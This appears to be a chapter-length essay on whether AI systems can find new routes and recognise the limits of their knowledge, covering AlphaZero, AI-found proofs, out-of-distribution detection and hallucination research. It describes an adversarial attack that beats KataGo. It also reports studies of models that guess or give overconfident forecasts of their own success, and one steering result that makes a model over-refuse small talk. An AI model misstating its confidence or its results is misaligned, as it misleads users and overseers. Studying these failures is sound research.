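AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, uses a neural network to decide which sequences of moves to examine. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the network takes a position and produces two outputs. The first is a probability for each possible move, called the prior, which is high for moves that look promising. The second is an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

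Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to build a tree. The root is the current position, and the branches are the moves examined so far. For each move, the program stores a visit count n, the number of times the search has gone through that move, and an average value Q of the positions the move has led to. The program repeats a cycle of selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

During selection, the program starts at the root and takes the move with the highest score:

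Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

P is the move's prior, N is the total number of visits to the position, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. The program follows the chosen move and selects again from the next position until it reaches one not yet in the tree. Expansion adds that position and its legal moves, all with visit counts of zero. In evaluation, the network estimates the new position's value and supplies priors for its moves. Backup carries the value along the path to the root, reversing its sign for the opponent's moves. The program adds one visit to each move on the path and updates the move's average value. For example, if a move had three visits with an average of 0.2 and the new value is −0.6, its average falls to 0.

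When the time for a move runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the priors limit the breadth of the tree by letting the program neglect unpromising moves, and the values limit its depth because the program doesn't have to play every line to the end.

The second term of the score is large for moves that the search has rarely visited. Suppose c = 1 and the search has visited a position 10,000 times:

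| Move | Average value Q | Prior P | Visits n | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Untried move | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The program examines the untried move next, even though the network gave it a prior of only 1%. If the network values the resulting position at −0.2, the move's score drops to −0.2 + 0.01 × 100/2 = 0.3, and the search returns to the favourite. The second term grows with N, so the search would try the move again after about 26,000 visits.

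In practice, the search would not have left this move untried for so long, because its score would have passed the favourite's after about 3,800 visits. But during training AlphaZero ran only 800 cycles before choosing each move, and the untried move would then score only 0.28. DeepMind therefore added random noise to the priors at the root. If the noise raises this move's prior from 0.01 to 0.05, its score after 800 visits is 1.4, which is high enough for the search to try it.

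A visit count of zero means a move is legal but untested, like the third exit at E in the toy town. The visit counts are therefore a small record of what the program has not explored, and the second term is a simple exploration bonus. The record covers only the current tree, and the program doesn't keep it after the game.

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Training moves the network's value estimates closer to the actual results of the games, and its priors closer to the share of search visits each move received. If searching shows that an unlikely-looking move is good, the network gradually learns to rate that move highly before the search begins.

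### A narrow system that makes new routes

AlphaZero started with random parameters and trained without human games. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version then played Stockfish 100 times without losing, though it searched only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also discovered the 12 openings that people play most often.

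Search accounts for much of this strength. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. With a gap that large, the version without search would almost never beat the version with it.

AlphaZero refutes the simple form of the claim, that a narrow system can only repeat or join routes from its examples. It is about as narrow as a system can be, since DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game and the chess copy can't play Go. Yet it started with no examples, so its routes couldn't have come from them. When an opponent blocks a plan, it can also find a new route by searching again from the resulting position, which it may never have encountered before. Premises 1 to 3 may still describe the network by itself, but not the network combined with search.

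From any position, the rules give every legal move and the position it leads to. They also determine when the game is over and who has won. People wrote both these rules and the search procedure into the program. Roitblat would rightly call this anthropogenic debt, but people did not supply the routes that the search finds.

DeepMind's *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) later introduced MuZero, a program that learns a substitute for the rules. One learned function turns the board or video game screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second predicts the next hidden state from the current one and a move, so MuZero can search through imagined moves. Training compares several imagined steps in a row with what happened in a real game. The hidden states have to lead to accurate predictions of good moves, values and rewards, but they don't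 have to reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and got the best results of its time on a set of Atari video games.

A learned model can be wrong about situations the system seldom encounters. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that MuZero's model became inaccurate when researchers used it to evaluate ways of playing unlike MuZero's own. The priors partly hide this problem by keeping the search close to moves MuZero already tends to choose, but this also limits how far the search can improve on those moves.

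### The ring that KataGo does not see

Exact rules don't remove every blind spot either. KataGo is a Go program that works much like AlphaZero and plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat it. This program played a frozen copy of KataGo repeatedly and eventually won more than 97% of games, without playing Go well in the ordinary sense.

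Players of Go capture stones by surrounding them. In the cyclic attack, the attacker lets the Go program KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late, and loses all of it. The attack worked even when KataGo used ten million visits for each move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

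Silver and colleagues argued that tree search protects against a network's mistakes because the errors tend to cancel when the search averages many evaluations. For example, errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2 average to zero. But if the network overrates the ring by 0.8 in every position, the average is also too high by 0.8. The search could still find the danger by following a line of play to the capture. However, it spends few visits on moves with low priors, and the values along the way don't indicate a problem.

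The visit counts record how often the search examined a move, but not whether the network judged the results correctly. KataGo therefore has a record of the moves it hasn't tried, but no record of the kinds of position it misunderstands. The gap claim is true of KataGo only for those kinds of position.

KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and two others: training attackers and defenders against each other in repeated rounds, and using a different type of network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none held against newly trained attackers.

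A new version of the cyclic attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The developer added more training positions in February 2024. The researchers then trained another attacker, which made a bigger, more oblong ring and beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits per move. The defences had reduced the attack's success rate, which was earlier above 97%. But KataGo seems to have learned about the particular rings in its new examples without learning how to judge rings in general, whereas people find all of these positions easy to handle.

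These are worst-case results. A trained opponent had to look for the weakness, and someone playing normally against KataGo probably wouldn't find it.

### Proofs as routes

A mathematical proof is also a route, which leads from accepted statements to a theorem by steps that logic allows. Lean is a language for writing proofs precisely enough for a program to check that every step is allowed, roughly as the rules of chess determine which moves AlphaZero can make. But a chess position has a few dozen legal moves, while the next step of a proof can introduce any definition or lemma (an intermediate result). A step can also be valid without bringing the proof closer to the theorem.

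AI systems proved many famous theorems in this way in the second half of 2026. One was the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It implies that waves that focus very sharply can't stay focused, so they are usually much less concentrated than at their peak. Mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and an OpenAI model proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026. The model's proof also settled two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

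On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. It implies that the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by at most √x, ignoring small factors. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than people have ever written in that language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

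The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. AI systems produced some of the recent solutions alone, and people who relied heavily on AI produced others.

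Counterexamples were a minority of the AI results in two samples of math problems, though one might expect AI to find mostly those. Refuting a statement about all numbers takes only one number for which it fails, and a fast machine can try a great many, while a proof has to cover every case. djbinder examined the top 300 problems and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a similar figure of 78 counterexamples, or 21%, for 372 problems on which OpenAI published results in October. The two samples overlap, so they are not fully independent.

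Even finding a counterexample may take more than trying candidates. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a December result about a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Most of the difficulty in such a case is proving that the space has both properties.

These systems still fail on most of the open problems they try. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems (9%). In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. Bloom had picked the problems for their difficulty and interest, and the models had to write their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom point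 out that people announce successes and rarely failures, so a list of solved problems doesn't show how often the method works.

### How the systems found the proofs

There is little public information about how the systems found these proofs. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes almost all of the 372 results to one agent working from one prompt. The average result took about three hours of computing on an ordinary ChatGPT Pro setup, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI said that finding the solutions for ten earlier results from August cost about $2,000 in total, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

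These budgets rule out brute force, but they don't show how the model used its three hours. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems, so outsiders can't tell how much the model compared alternatives, as AlphaZero does, or whether it mostly followed one line of thought and backed up when that failed.

The model had a local smoothing proof in ordinary mathematical language on 18 October, and the Lean version followed a day later. Lean therefore verified a finished proof and did not help the model find it. Only 42% of the October problems have a complete Lean proof. Within days of their release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

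MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of how he and Claude found the proof. Alpöge steered the work from a simpler mathematical setting to one where he thought two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So a person chose where to search, and the model found at least one important part of the route. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence about what an AI system can do alone than the local smoothing proof, even though the theorem is more famous.

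### Known methods or new concepts?

Adamczewski and Bloom place models' solutions on a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Further along, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can count as real research. They warn that it is often hard to judge where a given solution belongs.

Several of the 2026 results combine known ideas from distant areas of mathematics. Roman Sauer, a mathematician and contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory. He recognised this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Nobody had thought to use it on those problems before, and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

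Other results extend a method that people had already developed. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) discussed a proof by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, produced with significant AI input, that some equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Earlier work had shown this only for a rougher force. The proof builds on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which adds ever smaller and faster ripples to an existing flow.

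OpenAI's October release also contained a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error in estimating how many primes there are below x. The limit is about x^(7/8) instead of √x, so for x = 10^16 it is about 100 trillion instead of 100 million. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with particular factors, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

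Another October result looks more like finding a way around an obstacle. In 1970, mathematicians finished proving that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about solutions in fractions stayed open because the obvious way to settle it required a certain kind of definition of the whole numbers in terms of fractions, and nobody could find one. OpenAI's proof settles the question without that definition, using two other new results from the same release.

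The local smoothing proof depends on a new auxiliary equation that the model constructed for it, as 杨 reported in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026). Mathematicians often introduce auxiliary equations, so whether this one is a new concept or a clever use of old ones is partly a matter of definition. But Roitblat predicted that such models could not solve a problem that needs an unpublished insight, and a single clear counterexample would refute him. This proof is a good candidate, since experts had worked on local smoothing for 35 years without finding the equation. Defending the prediction would require a definition of "insight" so strict that most human theorems wouldn't contain any.

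Nobody can yet place the Riemann proof on the spectrum. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The Riemann proof came last when Tao ranked November's results by how well mathematicians had "digested" them (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge expects much shorter versions are possible.

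In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) credits the October papers with clever new ideas and expects mathematicians to do new things with those ideas once they understand them. Whether they do would be a better test of the papers' originality than anyone's first impression. If the papers mostly recombine known methods, specialists will absorb them quickly, but a new concept should lead to more theorems that were previously out of reach.

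### Tasks without a checker

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a reliable way to test an answer, as there is for a proof or a game of Go. Advising a company on strategy is open-ended because the results may take years to appear, and even then the advice may not have caused them.

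Search works much better with a test of this kind. Suppose a system gets a problem right once in 100 independent attempts. If it makes 500 attempts, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one is right, and the test can identify it. Without the test, the system has no way to choose among its 500 answers, so its chance of giving a right one is still 1%. Verifiable tasks are also easier to train on, because the test can produce a reward automatically.

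The best reply is that finding a proof is itself largely open-ended. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not whether it is worth proving. A 100-step proof with only ten reasonable options at each step has 10^100 possible sequences, far too many to try. A model that finds the right one in three hours must be good at picking promising steps, and Lean did not provide that ability. Researchers need similar judgement in subjects where nobody can prove anything.

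Kapoor and colleagues could answer that this judgement may depend on having had a checker in training. AlphaZero's network also evaluates positions that the rules don't score, but it learned to do so from millions of games that ended in a definite result. Models that do mathematics may have learned this judgement in a similar way. If so, it might not carry over to company strategy.

KataGo is a cautionary example because it evaluates positions at a superhuman level on average but is badly wrong about rings of stones. In Go, that kind of error loses the game. In mathematics, it usually only wastes computing time, because the checker rejects the faulty proof and the system can try again. In an open-ended task, the error may end up in the answer, and the user might not notice.

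Some tasks that need careful human review can be turned into tasks that a machine can check. MoveTheNeedle.news gives the example of proving that critical software has no bugs. Choosing a worthwhile question is harder to convert in this way. Somebody had already selected the 4,000 problems that OpenAI's model tried, and Riemann had stated his hypothesis 167 years before Claude helped to prove it. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is now "solving" mathematics as people say it solved chess and Go. The rules of those games fix what counts as winning, whereas mathematicians also have to decide which theorems are worth having.

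## Can a model tell where its knowledge ends?

A system without a checker can still avoid some mistakes if it can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, because it can then decline to answer, ask a person or look the matter up. The gap claim implies that trained models cannot identify those answers. According to premises 4 and 6, training leaves a model with no record of what its examples missed, so it fails without warning.

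### Two kinds of uncertainty

Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times and seen heads half the time is still unsure about the next toss, and more tosses won't help. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from irreducible noise. Someone holding an unfamiliar bent coin is unsure too, but a few hundred tosses would tell them how often it lands heads. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more data could reduce. Both people might put the chance of heads at 50%, so the probability alone doesn't show which kind of uncertainty they have. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists the inability to separate the two as one cause of overconfidence in LLMs.

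Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often things happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is also calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Distinguishing wet days from dry ones is a separate ability called discrimination. A common measure of it is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wet day received a higher probability of rain than a randomly chosen dry day. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect discrimination scores 1.

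Calibration is measured as an average over cases from one source, so confident errors on a rare kind of input hardly affect it. Good calibration on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise unfamiliar ones.

### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier computes a score f for each possible answer, then usually converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

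P(class k) = e^(fₖ) / Σ e^(fᵣ)

With two classes, the probability of the leading class depends only on the difference d between the scores, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Suppose d = 2x and all the training examples lie between x = −1 and x = 1. At x = 1, the edge of the data, the classifier's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. Its confidence keeps rising beyond that edge, where it has no examples, and at x = 5 it reaches 1/(1 + e^(−10)), or 99.995%.

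Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for nearly all ReLU classifiers, moving an input far enough in almost any direction brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100%. Far from the data, the class scores continue in straight lines, so the differences between them usually keep growing. The theorem assumes that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in every direction, and such a match would be very unusual in a trained network.

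Adjusting the probabilities afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Engineers often improve calibration on familiar inputs by dividing the scores by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the difference in the example becomes 0.2x, so the classifier still reaches 88% confidence at x = 10 and 99.995% at x = 50. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the classifier's confidence in these answers is high.

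The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, although networks that label abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty have a similar fault. Overconfidence far from the data is a property of particular architectures, not of learning from examples in general. In a radial basis function network, for example, each training example adds a term to a class's score, and that term shrinks rapidly as the input gets farther from the example. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so all the classes get nearly the same score. With ten classes, each one's probability approaches 10%. Hein and colleagues called getting a similar guarantee for neural networks a "very important open problem".

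### Remedies and how they fail

Hein and colleagues trained the network to be unsure about unfamiliar images. They made noise images by scrambling the pixels of training images or choosing pixels at random, then blurring the results. These images made up half of each training batch, and the training objective penalised any confident answer to them. The network was still overconfident about images very close to the noise, so in a stronger version they searched around each noise image for the one that made the network most confident and trained on that. The stronger version also lowered confidence on images from unrelated datasets, with little loss of accuracy on the original task. However, the method depends on someone choosing images to represent unfamiliar input, and random noise has little in common with an unfamiliar real scene, such as a cow on a beach.

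Another remedy is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting parameters, give each one the same input and treat disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. This fails when the networks make similar mistakes. Suppose five ReLU networks learn y = x² from examples between −1 and 1, and past x = 1 they continue in straight lines with slopes between 1.9 and 2.1. At x = 3, they all predict values between 4.8 and 5.2, but the correct value is 9. They agree because they have the same inductive bias. Hein and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, wrote that ensembles can't be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. This seems too sweeping, since an ensemble can detect an unfamiliar input when its members extrapolate differently.

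Bayesian methods consider many functions instead of a handful. They start with a prior, which is a measure of how plausible each function is before any data arrive, and then give more weight to functions that fit the examples. The curves y = x² + c·x(x − 1)(x + 1) all pass through the same three points. If c is typically within 0.1 of zero under the prior, y is uncertain by about 0.04 at x = 0.5 and by about 2.4 at x = 3, so the uncertainty grows away from the data, as it should.

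The result depends on how good the prior is. If the true curve has a sharp bump between two of the points, and no curve in the family has one, the method will give a small uncertainty where it is most wrong. For large networks, the calculation is far too big to do exactly. One approximation, called dropout, switches off random units in the network, repeats this many times and measures how much the output varies. It tests variations on one trained network, so it can miss very different functions that fit the examples equally well. Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method, allow an exact calculation for modest amounts of data, and engineers also use them to decide where to look next.

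A fourth approach measures how far a new input is from the training examples. The system stores the features the network computed for those examples, computes the same features for the new input, and raises an alarm if the nearest stored example is too far away. In Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments, distance in learned features predicted mistakes, which suggests that it is a sensible signal. But a network may not have learned the features that matter. The network that distinguished stars from moons by their position would give a square in the top right corner nearly the same features as the stars, so the system would raise no alarm.

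### Can a detector be learned at all?

All of these signals can serve as an out-of-distribution detector, a program that scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The threshold is hard to set when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, there will be about 50 false alarms for every correct one, and people may start to ignore them all.

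Telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones is also difficult in theory, because a detector's developers usually have examples of only the familiar kind. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) identifies a condition that must hold for a program to learn this task from a finite number of examples, and uses it to prove that in several settings no learning method succeeds. Intuitively, detection can fail when some unfamiliar inputs look exactly like familiar ones. A detector that accepts the familiar inputs must then accept those as well, and the familiar examples alone don't show how common such cases will be.

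Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that detectors work reasonably well despite the pessimistic theory. They distinguish between uniform learnability, where one number of examples is enough for every problem of a given type, and non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the problem. Several of the negative results become positive when only non-uniform learnability is required. A detector may then learn its task eventually, but its developers can't always know in advance how many examples it will need. A useful detector for a particular kind of novelty therefore remains possible, even though the theorems rule out one that works for every kind.

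### Known and unknown names

Language models have shown some knowledge of their own limits. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the probability a model gives that it knows the answer to a question, and found that models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a related result for GPT-4. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but less so after later training with rewards.

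Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for the source of such knowledge. They collected names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning.

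Across all four kinds of names, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated the known-name feature, while the invented "Turquoise Submarine" activated the unknown-name feature. The unknown-name feature was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the model's training data ended.

The features affect what the model does. The chat version of the smaller model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. When the researchers strengthened the known-name feature, the model made up an answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous player. The unknown-name feature seems to work partly by blocking recall. Later parts of the network normally retrieve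 facts about a name by attending to it, and the feature reduces that attention.

These features came from the version of the model trained only to predict text, before any chat training. Predicting text doesn't require a record of which names the model knows, but training produced one anyway. Premise 4 is therefore too strong as it stands, as was the inference from premise 2 to premise 3.

This record is rough. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. They also looked for features that predict wrong answers to questions the model does attempt. The best one was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", said of a fire's cause, and it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

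### Why a familiar name can produce a false answer

In a March 2025 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's researchers described how similar features control refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when the model responds to a user. If the question mentions a familiar name, other features suppress this group and the model answers. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers basketball. Asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologises and declines to answer. When the researchers activated the known-name features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

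The same mechanism can cause errors. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. The known-name features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they kept the model from declining even though it didn't know the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined. Without this intervention, it had declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

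The signal therefore seems to track whether a name is familiar, which doesn't guarantee that the model can answer a particular question about it. The researchers doubted that the mechanism reflects a deeper awareness of the model's knowledge. Their interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

A signal for declining to answer can also activate when no information is missing. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an internal pattern, derived from sets of questions and answers, that makes models withhold answers. Adding it raised the share of withheld answers to 88–98% on questions that were subjective, ambiguous or about recent events, where withholding is reasonable. But it also raised the share on small talk, from 8–14% to 64–90%. One model responded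 to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no prior conversation or context. The pattern seems to control withholding whatever the reason for it.

### Scoring that makes guessing pay

A model may have a usable signal of its ignorance and still guess. Kalai and colleagues trace this to two stages of development.

During pretraining, errors come from facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a calibrated pretrained model will be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai,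 Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, stresses that models make these errors even when the training data contain none.

The next stage could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

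Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper gives it as 2, apparently by mistake):

| Chance of being right | Expected score, ordinary test | Expected score, 3-point penalty | Best choice with the penalty |
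|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | Decline |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Decline |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model's accuracy is two points higher, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

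This account covers only guesses made when the model has some indication that its answer may be wrong. Changing the penalty won't prevent errors that come without such an indication. A model can follow the rule in the table only if its estimate of p is good. Kalai and colleagues argue that making a good estimate takes much less computation than answering correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one with a little knowledge has to estimate whether it is enough to answer.

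### How often current models decline

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a test with such a penalty. Its 6,000 difficult factual questions cover 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. Models can't use tools and are told that declining is better than being wrong. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model doesn't get right, so it measures how often a model gives a false answer when it could have declined.

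In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the best score, 4.8, because it declined more often.

Scores have risen a lot since then, even though the testers have removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, now puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 67 and 79% of questions right. It therefore got about 12% wrong, and its hallucination rate must be roughly 57%, which means it still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. It makes far fewer errors than the models of 2025 mainly because it has more knowledge.

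Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of only 4%. When they lack the right answer, they nearly always avoid giving a false one, so Premise 6 doesn't describe them on questions of this type. But a low rate doesn't prove good judgement, because a model can also get one by declining questions it could have answered. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has a rate of 8%.

Missing facts are only one reason to decline to answer. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test built from 20 question sets, covers several others. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), some of its questions have answers that nobody knows. Others rest on a false premise, have several readings, ask for a subjective opinion or have an answer that changed after training. *EARS* (2026) reports that even strong reasoning models often answered when they should have declined. Extra training in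 reasoning made this worse, according to *PhantomBench* (2026), which would be expected under the incentive account if the training rewarded only right answers. These results are for 2025 models, and the Gemini scores suggest that the problem isn't permanent.

PhantomBench tests models on concepts that don't exist. A model's behaviour on these concepts was a good predictor of its behaviour on real but rare ones. Testers can therefore study where a model's knowledge ends without first finding out which obscure facts were in its training data.

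### Forecasting success at a task

A task such as repairing software takes many steps, so knowing the relevant facts isn't enough to predict success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real programming problems that typically require changes to several files. For each task, a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. The copy could read the files but couldn't run any code.

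| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and their forecasts barely separated successes from failures. Seeing the finished repair didn't improve the forecasts and may have made them worse, perhaps because a plausible-looking repair is reassuring, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one task where the repair failed, the copy of the model that saw only the problem gave a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, while the copy that saw the finished repair gave 82%.

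Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters. The drop didn't help predict failure, because it was slightly larger on the tasks that Claude went on to solve.

Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this lowered forecasts about equally for successes and failures, and a simple statistical correction worked much better. Such a correction can make forecasts match the overall success rate, but it can't show which tasks will fail.

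Comparing different models didn't solve the problem either. In 87% of tasks, all three models made the same forecast before starting work about whether the repair would succeed, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. An ensemble of these models would have given few warnings.

Other tests have found the same bias. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated its success on single-step tasks, though most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't. *Blind Spots* (2026) collected models' forecasts of their own success on tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer. On one set of tasks, the forecasts exceeded the true success rate by 13 points for GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, all the models lowered their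 forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models that control a simulated body. Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success, then lowered their estimates as they worked. Their judgements after the task were more accurate than their forecasts, but they were also more confident, so they remained overconfident. These models respond to evidence of failure, but often only after they have had difficulty.

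### What a warning leaves out

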